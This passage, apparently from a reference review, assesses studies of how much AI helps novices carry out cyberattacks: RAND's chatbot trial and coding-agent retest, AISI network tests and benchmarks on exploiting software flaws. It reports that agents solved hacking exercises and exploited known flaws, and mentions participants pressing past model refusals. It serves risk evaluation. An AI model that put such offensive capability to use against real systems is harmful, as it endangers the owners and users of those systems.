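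As of early December 2026, no bench trial of beginners using the newer models appears to have been published. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer. In February, METR called for a large trial about every six months, and reported that the one in Massachusetts had cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while that trial was running. Finding people who could organise such a study was a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would have been fairly cheap.

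According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of the risk also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts.

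## A cyberattack trial with chatbots, repeated with coding agents

Attacking a computer network takes no manual skill and usually gives quick feedback, so AI seemed likely to help beginners more with cyberattacks than it had with laboratory work. RAND tested this for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. It found no reliable gain from 2025 chatbots, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises. A few months later, RAND gave the same exercises to a coding agent, which solved all of them.

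### 157 people and three exercises

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Of the 157 participants, half could use AI and half could not. RAND was mainly interested in attackers below expert level, so it sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

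RAND built three exercises in a format that security trainers call capture the flag. The attacker has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve hidden "flags", according to the AI Security Institute, which gives AI models the same kind of test. A flag is usually a short piece of text that proves the attacker got in. Each RAND exercise was a chain of questions that led through an attack from beginning to end.

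People in the AI group had chatbot access to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models did not interact with the target directly, so participants had to enter every command themselves.

In every skill tier, most differences in whole-attack completion between people with and without AI were too small to be statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder exercises, with or without AI, so we can learn much from completion rates only on the easiest one. AI raised completion of that exercise by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

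Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more. The trial's 157 people were too few to give narrow intervals, however they were divided into tiers and two groups. To illustrate with invented group sizes and completion rates, suppose each tier had 40 people with AI and 40 without. A gain of 18 points would then mean about seven more novices finishing, and a gain of 5 points would mean two more technical participants finishing. If 20% of novices finished without AI and 38% with it, the 95% interval for their gain would run from just below zero to about 37 points. The 13-point gap between the tiers' gains would be even less certain. If about half of the technical participants finished, the interval for that gap would run from roughly −16 to 42 points, so the technical participants might have gained more.

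The speed results have the same weakness. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither figure was statistically significant. Both figures also leave out everyone who didn't finish. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slow, which would make the AI group's average look worse than it should. The time limit may also have hidden some of the speedup by removing the slowest people in the control group from the comparison. The real speedup for novices could therefore be greater than 2.2 times, but there could also be no speedup.

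Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and two-fifths of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with safeguards slowing people down.

### Getting started and getting to the end

The trial's most interesting result is that AI helped novices most on the first questions in the chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

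RAND uses "execution" more narrowly than this reference uses "execution help" earlier. A chatbot that corrects a beginner's first command is giving execution help, but RAND would count the benefit as onboarding. Onboarding also includes explaining what a tool is for, which is closer to retrieval, and encouraging the beginner to keep going. RAND's distinction therefore shows when people benefited, but not which kind of help they got.

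The trial's result does count against one version of the execution explanation, in which AI helps beginners at every step. In the earlier ten-step example, raising a beginner's chance of success from 80% to 95% at every step raised the completion rate from 11% to about 60%. If AI raises the chance of success only at the first two steps, the completion rate reaches just 15%, because many more people get past those steps but most of them still get stuck later. The trial found roughly this pattern, with gains on the early questions and little reliable change in the number of people who finished.

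Still, the pattern could mislead, because only people who get past the earlier questions in a chain reach the later ones, and AI changes who those people are. Suppose that 10 of 40 novices without AI get past the opening questions and five of them finish. With AI, 20 of 40 get past the opening and ten finish. In both groups, half of those who get past the opening finish, so a simple comparison would show no benefit from AI on the later questions. But the ten extra people in the AI group are weaker. If only two of them would have finished without AI's help on the later questions, that help produced three more finishers.

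The models may also have given worse help as the attacks went on. Early in an exercise, a beginner can describe the situation in two sentences. Several hours later, the state of the attack depends on everything tried so far, and the chatbot has only the details the beginner thought to mention. This is the problem of mismatched salience that Collins described, and it should get worse with every step. If so, the models of 2025 might have been able to help with the later questions had they had access to the full state of the attack.

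The bench trial in Massachusetts produced a similar pattern. Participants started more tasks, but no more of them finished the core ones. Similar results in two such different fields make it more believable that chatbots of that generation were better at helping beginners start tasks than finish them, though neither trial was large enough to establish this.

Onboarding may also matter more outside a trial than in one, because everyone in RAND's study, including the control group, had already agreed to spend hours on hacking exercises. RAND advises companies' security teams to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

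Aguirre and colleagues also recommend that future studies focus on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This makes sense because one hard step can limit how many people finish. If nine steps each have a 95% chance of success and one has a 10% chance, about 6% of people complete all ten. Raising the hard step to 50% increases completion to about 32%, while making the other nine certain increases it only to 10%. On RAND's harder exercises, help with the opening can't have removed the bottleneck, because nearly everyone still failed.

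### The same exercises, given to an agent

On 25 June 2026, four weeks after the trial report appeared, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote plain prompts that showed no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and otherwise did little except deal with processes that stopped responding.

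| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot | Coding agent |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The agent |
| Who used the AI | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours for the harder exercises | Under an hour for each exercise |
| Harder exercises | Almost nobody finished | Solved |
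| Comparison without AI | Randomised control group | None |

Both models were publicly available. Sperisen and colleagues stress this because most of the attention that spring had gone to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that even fairly skilled people had failed to carry out with chatbots.

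The result shows that the agent could solve the exercises, but not how often it does. An agent that solves an exercise on one run may fail on the next, because these models don't give the same answer every time. Low reliability matters less to an attacker, though, when each attempt costs $7. An agent that succeeded one time in four would cost about $28 per success on average. A novice in the trial who failed after eight hours was unlikely to make three more attempts.

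Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. They warn that if a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next one may be quicker and cheaper, and investigators may find it harder to work out who did what. This is also a flaw in the retest, because a run that starts from another model's progress is weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone. The flaw is unlikely to explain the overall result, since some model had to make the first progress.

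### A better model, or a better way of using it

The retest used newer models than the trial, and they could act on the target themselves instead of advising a person who did.

There is good evidence that the models themselves had improved. AISI estimates how long cybersecurity tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest ones that AI can complete on its own with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that, at 80% reliability, the length of these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. RAND describes the trial's chatbots as the leading models of August 2025 and its retest as showing what AI could do by April 2026. Over those eight months, the length of the tasks would roughly triple at AISI's February rate, or double at the slower rate it had estimated the previous November.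 An improvement of that size could let a model solve an exercise that had been slightly too hard for it.

The switch from chatbots to coding agents probably mattered as well. A coding agent doesn't rely on a beginner to paste the right things into the chat, and it doesn't get discouraged. A person using a chatbot has to read each answer and type or paste the next command, so an eight-hour session contains perhaps a few hundred exchanges. An agent can get through that many in a fraction of the time. If the later questions in the trial were hard mainly because people lost track or gave up, an agent would make them much easier even without a better model.

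The retest changed both the models and the way they were used, so it can't separate the two effects. To do that, RAND would also have had to run the 2025 models as agents and let novices use the 2026 models as chatbots. If the 2025 models had solved the exercises as agents, the chatbot format was what had held the novices back. The models' ability would have been the main obstacle if novices had succeeded with the 2026 models in a chat window. Both runs were possible in principle, and the first would have cost little money.

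The retest also differed from the trial in that no beginners took part, so none were randomly assigned to work with or without the agent. It measured what an agent could do with almost no human help, and RAND then inferred what a novice could do with the agent. The retest therefore didn't measure uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also treats as a change in what people can do.

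Randomisation protects a comparison against unnoticed differences between groups, such as one group having slightly more experience. Such a difference could not plausibly explain a change from almost nobody finishing in eight hours to an agent finishing in one. The trial's control group is also a useful comparison for the retest, although the researchers recruited it for another purpose. We can be confident that AI became able to do these exercises, but much less sure how many novices would succeed with the agent. The retest also gives no estimate of how much of the change came from using an agent instead of a chatbot.

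The retest suggests, though only indirectly, that the agent succeeded by using old methods rather than new ones. Designers of a capture-the-flag exercise normally know how to solve it, because they put the weakness there, so the agent didn't need to discover anything that no human knew. It had to complete a long series of fairly ordinary steps, which the participants couldn't do. However, the agent carried out these steps itself instead of helping a person do so. It is harder to say whether it also mattered that the model already knew where to look, because neither study compared people or agents who had a written description of the weakness with others who didn't.

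### What the person still has to do

Sperisen and colleagues contrast the agent's user with the script kiddie, who needed a more skilled programmer to prepare the code even for a known vulnerability. Claude Code can now write and run that code on demand, so its user isn't limited to one fixed tool, as a Firesheep user was.

RAND acknowledges that some people without technical experience would find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but it expects this barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can talk them through the installation. The trial found that chatbots gave this kind of onboarding help, but its participants then got stuck on work that the agent would now do for them. If so, onboarding uplift matters more now than it did during the trial, when getting started mostly led to failure.

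Plain prompts are good evidence that the user needs little technical vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the user needs no judgement, because the people who typed them were RAND researchers who had spent months on these exercises. They knew that each exercise could be solved and roughly what success looked like. They could probably also tell whether a process had hung or was just slow. A beginner might stop a run that was about to succeed, or wait three hours for one that had stopped working. A test with novices would show whether this matters much, and it would be far cheaper than a bench trial in biology.

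An exercise also leaves out much of an attacker's work. Participants are given a target made vulnerable on purpose, told what to look for, and can confirm success with the flag. A real attacker has to decide whom to attack and why, and may have to judge whether the agent's report of success is true. Getting into a network is also rarely an attacker's final goal. Someone who wants money still has to turn the access into money without getting caught, and RAND's exercises did not test that.

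Human judgement may still help with the technical part when the target is less simple. In November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Beyond Automation* that most people working with a coding agent got into the internal part of a test network, which the same agent failed to do alone. That agent ran on a different model, and its users had experience of security testing, so the result doesn't contradict RAND's. But it suggests that "anyone who can install Claude Code" is a better description of who can attack simple targets than of who can carry out attacks in general.

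RAND goes further and says it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Three exercises are limited evidence for a claim about many systems. But an unpatched system resembles a capture-the-flag exercise in that it contains a weakness somebody has already found. The inference is more convincing for neglected systems than for networks whose owners keep them up to date.

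### Targets that nobody was defending

The targets in both RAND studies had weaknesses, but nobody was watching for an intruder, closing accounts or disconnecting machines. A real security team might notice a burst of strange activity and cut it off before the hour was up. The agent's speed could therefore be misleading, because it didn't have to avoid detection. An attacker who had to do so might need to work much more slowly, or might fail.

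A defender would probably hinder a novice more than an expert. After a security team removes an intruder, someone has to work out how the team detected the attack and decide whether to try again. An expert can help the agent with this, but a novice has to leave it to the agent. The retest didn't include any situation that required this decision.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that defenders have AI as well. If AI makes attacks easier but also helps companies find and fix their weaknesses sooner, a test that measures only attackers will overstate the change in risk. They therefore recommend tests with active defenders, though they acknowledge that these are more complicated and expensive to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that beats an administrator at a small firm might fail against a bank, so a success rate would mean little without a description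 of the defenders. One alternative is to use AI on both sides, as in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which compares attacking and defending agents under identical conditions. This keeps the defenders' skill constant but leaves out the human security staff whom most attackers would face.

The exercises have become too easy. In June, RAND thought capture-the-flag tests might be close to saturation, where the best models solve everything and their scores can no longer be used to compare them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built harder test networks. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the network Mythos Preview beat in April, and its builders did not deliberately leave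 a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

This answers the objection to the retest that an agent can only find weaknesses an examiner has planted, but not the objection about defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy either, and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and someone using the public version would face those safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

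The UK government, which tried leading models in its own cyber defence, similarly warns in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. This applies to defenders' tools as much as to attackers', so a high score on a test network is also poor evidence that AI will protect a real one.

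## Who gains more from help with code, beginners or experts

When a coding agent carries out a whole attack by itself, the skill of the person who started it makes little difference. But most AI help still leaves part of the work to the person, and researchers disagree about whether beginners or experts then gain more. Some expect skill levelling, in which AI brings weak performers closer to strong ones. Others expect amplification, in which people who already know the field pull further ahead.

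Workplace trials mostly suggest that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) summarises a study in which AI helped novice or lower-skilled customer-service staff resolve 30–34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced gained little. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* argues that AI widens the gap because it is more useful to people who can direct it and check what it produces. But in the experiment that compared education levels, the better-educated participants used the tool somewhat more effectively and still gained less than the less-educated.

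Who gains more also seems to depend on the task. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less-skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, and skilled users gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. The review also suggests that much of the narrowing between the two groups in simple writing may come from people handing in the AI's text almost unchanged.

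### Gain, gap and finishing

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things, such as steps completed or projects finished. Suppose a tide-table project has ten steps, and only a finished table is useful. Without AI, ten beginners complete two steps each. Of ten experts, four finish and six stop after step five, for an average of seven steps. With AI, the beginners average six steps, and six experts finish instead of four.

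| | Without AI | With AI, if all beginners improve equally | With AI, if half the beginners improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' average | 2 steps | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Experts' average | 7 steps | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| Gap between them | 5 steps | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| Beginners who finish | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Experts who finish | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Beginners gain four steps on average and experts one, so the gap shrinks from five steps to two. These averages don't show how many beginners finish. If every beginner stops at step six, beginners produce no new tide tables, and the only extra ones come from experts. The beginners' average would be the same if five finished and five stayed at step two.

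Comparing percentages adds to the confusion, because the same one-step gain would be a 50% improvement for the beginners and a 14% improvement for the experts.

For a harmful task, the number of people who succeed usually matters most, and that depends on how many try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore multiplies the number of attackers by their number of attempts to estimate how AI changes the volume of attacks. For example, if AI raised the success rate of 100 experts from 40% to 60% and that of 10,000 beginners from zero to 1%, 20 more experts and 100 more beginners would succeed. Each expert would still be 60 times as likely to succeed as each beginner.

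### Nearly one step further

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight hacking scenarios, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight scenarios.

A second analysis of the same data found no significant effect. It measured the effect separately in each scenario and combined the eight results into a "common language effect size", the chance that a randomly chosen person with the code gets further than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 would mean the code made no difference. The estimate was 0.59, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.72.

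The two results are compatible. Both estimates favour the code, but the second rests on only eight numbers, so its interval is wide enough to include no effect. As a rough check, if the code made no difference and each of the eight scenarios were a coin toss, a split of seven to one or more in either direction would still turn up about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. The analyses also measure different things, since a few people who get much further can raise the average without much changing how often the code group is ahead.

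The first analysis is better evidence about these eight scenarios, provided it adjusts for the possibility that one able person made several of the attempts. The second is better evidence about whether the help would extend to a new scenario. Neither shows how many more people finished, and a difference of 0.88 of a step could mean that several more finished or that no more did.

Among participants who attempted tasks both with and without the code, Che and colleagues found that those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this narrowing may be luck. Someone who does unusually badly on the internet-only task ranks low and will probably do better next time, with or without AI. If luck explained half the variation in scores, weak and strong performers would be about half as far apart on a second task even if nobody had help. Ranking people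 by a separate test beforehand avoids this problem. Top performers may also have had fewer steps left to gain.

The result suggests that the code was useful not only to the most talented beginners. It can't show whether beginners gain more than experts, because everyone in the study was a beginner. Aguirre and colleagues included more skilled people in RAND's trial, and their results tended to show larger gains for beginners, but the difference wasn't reliable.

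### Working out what a program does

A compiler turns a program's readable source code into machine instructions and discards most of the names and comments that explained the code. Reverse engineers work backwards from those instructions to find out what the program does. Defenders use this skill to study malicious software, and attackers use it to look for flaws.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, presented in February 2026) compared 24 experts and 24 novices at this work. Participants rated their own skill. The novices averaged two years of experience and the experts six, so the novices were juniors more than complete beginners. Each person studied two small programs, a server that takes remote commands and an encrypted file manager, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. They could read the code but not run it. The AI could summarise a section, suggest names,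 recognise standard algorithms and look for flaws. It ran on models from 2024, with GPT-4o as the default.

Participants then explained in writing how each program worked. Two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8 and agreed completely on 82 of the 96. The rate of understanding was the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices' rate rose from 0.04 points a minute without AI to 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded figures. Experts' rates barely changed, and the rate for novices with AI did not differ significantly from the experts'.

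The paper also gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, which would make the gain much smaller. That figure appears to be an error. The scores printed alongside it match the averages over both programs, with and without AI, and 0.06 is about the average of 0.04 and 0.07.

A more serious weakness is that people can get a higher rate by stopping early. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who scores 6 in 80, but understands much less. "Not significantly different from experts" is also a weaker claim than "as good as experts", especially with 24 people in each group.

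The most likely reason for the novices' gain is that the AI was good at recognising published methods. Thirteen sections of the two programs used standard algorithms with documentation online, and the AI named these correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, presumably a misprint for 0.04. On the other 37 sections, the AI got 57% right and people 65%. The AI's help was largely retrieval of known methods, which experts need less because they have seen the standard algorithms before. Experts with AI got through four of the standard sections much faster, but spent far longer on two sections that the programs' designers had written specially.

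The AI also did some harm. Three participants reported a flaw that didn't exist because the AI had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the affected sections. People who asked the AI to look for flaws tended to understand less, although those who were already stuck may have asked more often. Current models are much better at finding real flaws, so this problem has probably shrunk. The AI didn't increase the number of explanations containing a mistake, which was ten both with and without it.

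With the AI's help, novices went from 41 recovered names, types and comments to 67, but only the ones people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces the reader to commit to a guess about what the code does.

Results also varied widely around the doubled average. Among performers with AI, novices were five of the ten fastest and nine of the ten slowest.

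### A contest among volunteers

In March 2026 the training company Hack The Box announced that AI had made elite hacking teams three to four times as productive, an apparent case of amplification. The figures came from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest the company held in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges.

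The contest can support either view of who gains more, depending on whether one measures speed or challenges solved. Across all teams that solved a challenge, those with AI were typically 1.4 times as fast as those without, and in the top 5% they were 4.1 times as fast. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate in the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

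Even the speed figures are uncertain. Like those from RAND's trial, they leave out everyone who failed, which can make AI look slower than it is. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI teams were marginally slower on average, but they were 43% faster by Hack The Box's medians. A few very slow solutions could explain the difference, since they raise the average without changing the median much.

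Teams chose whether to use AI, although Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison, and the AI event attracted people who build agents. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth while supervising several agents alone, on six machines at first, and holding back because of the cost. *Cybersecurity AI* reports that the winner was an agent built for hacking. A comparison with ordinary teams therefore mixes the effect of AI with the entrants' expertise, money and preparation.

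The human-only field also differed at the bottom. More than half of its teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7. Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 figure by averaging the ratios for individual challenges, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But casual entrants could account for much of the apparent boost to weak teams. Some human-only teams may have used AI anyway. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins*, a notice about contest settings, acknowledges that some players already do.

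Hack The Box ranked teams by their results in the contest itself, so a team of beginners with an excellent AI agent would count as "elite". This is the most serious problem with using its figures to judge whether beginners or experts gain more. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the elite figures for AI also come from only about six teams.

People who choose to use AI may be stronger or weaker performers than those who don't, so self-selection can make AI look better or worse than it is. In a later contest, a 2026 event described in Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, agents made up 2.7% of registered accounts, yet 17 of the top 25 teams had one. Hack The Box says this doesn't prove that agents caused the good results. In other settings, weaker performers use AI more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found usage of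 39.3% among the lowest-rated fifth of staff and 18.3% among the highest-rated fifth.

### Skill in security and skill with AI

"Expert" can also mean either someone who knows the subject or someone experienced with AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) asked 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest about their knowledge of security and, separately, their experience with AI. All of them could use an AI assistant. Among participants who knew little about security, 64% of those with a lot of AI experience achieved intermediate to high scores, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one challenge or none.

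Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so their "AI experts" had practised what the contest tested. This weakens the apparent finding that skill with AI can make up for missing security knowledge. The contest also had no control group, so it can't show how much anyone gained from using AI.

Basque and colleagues found no benefit from earlier experience with AI, perhaps because their participants mostly clicked on features with ready-written prompts, whereas Tang's had to decide what to ask. One participant with no security experience kept asking the assistant to explain things and solved several challenges. Many of the lowest scorers repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, and succeeded only 13% of the time.

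Even the more skilled participants usually ran whatever the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds. Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to agents running the same models without human help. The best agent cost less than $100 and outscored every human team but one, so most teams with an assistant did worse than the model could alone.

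## Known software flaws, with and without the published description

When someone discloses a flaw in a program, a short description of it usually goes into a public database. Researchers can test how much an AI agent depends on published knowledge by giving it the vulnerable program, with or without the description, and comparing how often it succeeds. The biology study that gave everyone the paper lacked this comparison.

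Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that many published descriptions of software flaws leave out the steps for exploiting them, so an attacker has to work them out. An agent that succeeds with the description has done this work. Without the description, it must also find the flaw or remember it from training. These tests include no beginners, so they measure what agents can do and provide only indirect evidence of how much AI assistants help beginners.

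### Fifteen flaws in 2024

Fang and colleagues collected 15 disclosed flaws in open-source software, more than half of them rated high or critical. They built a simple GPT-4 agent with a browser, web search and a command line, and let it try to exploit each flaw five times. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 at least once (87%) when given the flaw's published description, and one (7%) without it. The 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 62–96% and 1–30%, but do not overlap.

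The 87% success rate overstates the agent's reliability a little, because a single try succeeded only 40% of the time. At $3.52 a try, each success cost an average of $8.80. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws even with the description, so having the published description was not enough on its own.

GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, so its success probably didn't come only from having seen the flaws in training. But it could search the web, so it might have used a description to find someone else's account of how to exploit the flaw.

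Without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of the five, so failure to find the flaws only partly explains its 7% success rate. If the description had helped only by pointing to the flaw, the agent should have exploited about four of those five. The description therefore seems to have helped with the exploiting as well, perhaps by explaining what goes wrong. The agent may also have been limited by how much text GPT-4 could handle at once. Fang and colleagues suspected that this was part of the reason it took slightly fewer actions without the description than with it (21.3 against 24.3 on average), although it had more to do.

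How well an agent does without a description also depends on how well hidden the flaws are. Two months earlier, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), from the same group, reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 11 of 15 flaws on simple practice websites without a description.

### More flaws, and four amounts of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one. Such an input proves that the flaw exists, but an attacker would usually need to do more than crash the program. Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports.

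CyberGym has four levels of information. At the first, the agent gets only the program and its code. The second adds a written description, typically about 24 words long, the third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the fourth adds the patch. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 at all four levels. It succeeded 3.5% of the time at the first level, about 9.4% at the second, and much more often at the third and fourth.

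| Agent's model and flaws | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 15 flaws, best of five tries | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1, 1,507 flaws | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1, only the 142 flaws disclosed after its training data ended | 5.6% | 3.5% |

The last row shows a much smaller benefit, with eight flaws reproduced using the description and five without it. One possible reason is that a description of an older flaw also helps the model recall what it read about that flaw in training. The numbers are too small to establish this, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between older and newer flaws in any of the four models they tested.

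The rates without a description also understate how good agents are at finding flaws, because an agent that finds a flaw other than the one being tested fails. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the agents also found nine that nobody had reported, which had been in the programs for at least 969 days on average. Wang and colleagues then had agents look for any flaw in 431 projects. GPT-5 found 22 unreported flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common.

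Wang and colleagues' best result with the description was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 of the flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI listed 74% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, and called the benchmark essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which explains some of the remaining failures. Anthropic has reported that leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time if a crash from any flaw counts.

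CyberGym can no longer separate the best agents when they have the published description of a flaw. Running them without it would still be informative, but the scoring would have to handle agents that find a different flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark of 920 flaws that covers the whole sequence of finding a flaw, proving that it exists and patching it.

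### Mythos Preview, at exploiting and at finding

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described a large improvement in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for each claim separately.

The evidence on exploiting software flaws is strong. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics who had said the two models were about equal were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

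No benchmark for finding flaws in source code still had room to show improvement, so Epoch AI looked at what happened when companies used the model. Across 21 organisations with access to it, the number of serious flaws entering the public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may reflect more searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws with almost any decent tool.

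Individual reports conflict on how good the model is at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. In one heavily audited code library, it found a single minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before. A start-up reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of lines of code. To find out whether newer models are better, someone would have to test an older and a newer one on the same code with the same budget.

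Epoch thinks the practical gain in finding flaws is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Part of the reason is that Mythos Preview is so good at exploiting flaws. An agent that suspects a flaw can try to exploit it, and if the attempt works, nobody has to check by hand whether the flaw is real. This makes skill at finding flaws hard to measure separately from skill at exploiting them.

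Epoch's index also mixes tests that supply a description of the flaw with tests that don't. Of the four sets of tests that account for much of Mythos Preview's lead, two supply the description and two leave the agent to find its own way in. One of the latter uses 405 cryptocurrency programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and Mythos Preview exploited all of those it was tested on. The other is the UK AI Security Institute's set of simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had improved significantly on multi-step attacks. So part of the jump in "exploiting" came from tests that also require the agent to find a weakness, though one that was already known to someone.

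Epoch's index also uses only one version of each benchmark, so it can't measure how much lower the same model would score on the same flaws without the description, as Fang and colleagues did in 2024. That gap has probably narrowed. Epoch cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview often built exploits that let it run arbitrary code, even with minimal information about the flaws, which earlier models could rarely do.

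### New flaws found by old methods

As a first approximation, help with exploiting a described flaw counts as execution help and finding an undisclosed one counts as new knowledge, though there are several exceptions.

An undisclosed flaw is a new finding, but the method used to find it may be decades old. This seems true of much of what agents find. Mozilla said Mythos Preview had found no entirely new classes of flaw. CyberGym was unlikely to reveal a new class, because it counts a success only when a standard checking program detects a type of error that the program was built to recognise.

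The flaws in these benchmarks are all public, even when an experimenter hides their descriptions from the agent. An agent that succeeds without the description has therefore rediscovered the flaw, or possibly remembered it. Rediscovery is good evidence that the agent could find undisclosed flaws of similar difficulty, but it doesn't produce new knowledge.

Exploiting flaws can also require invention. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Such a combination would count as a new method if nobody had published one like it, even if every flaw in it were known. Perhaps more often, the agent adapts published techniques. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was particularly effective at adapting public exploit techniques to awkward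 conditions and working out why its own attempts had failed, both of which are almost purely execution help.

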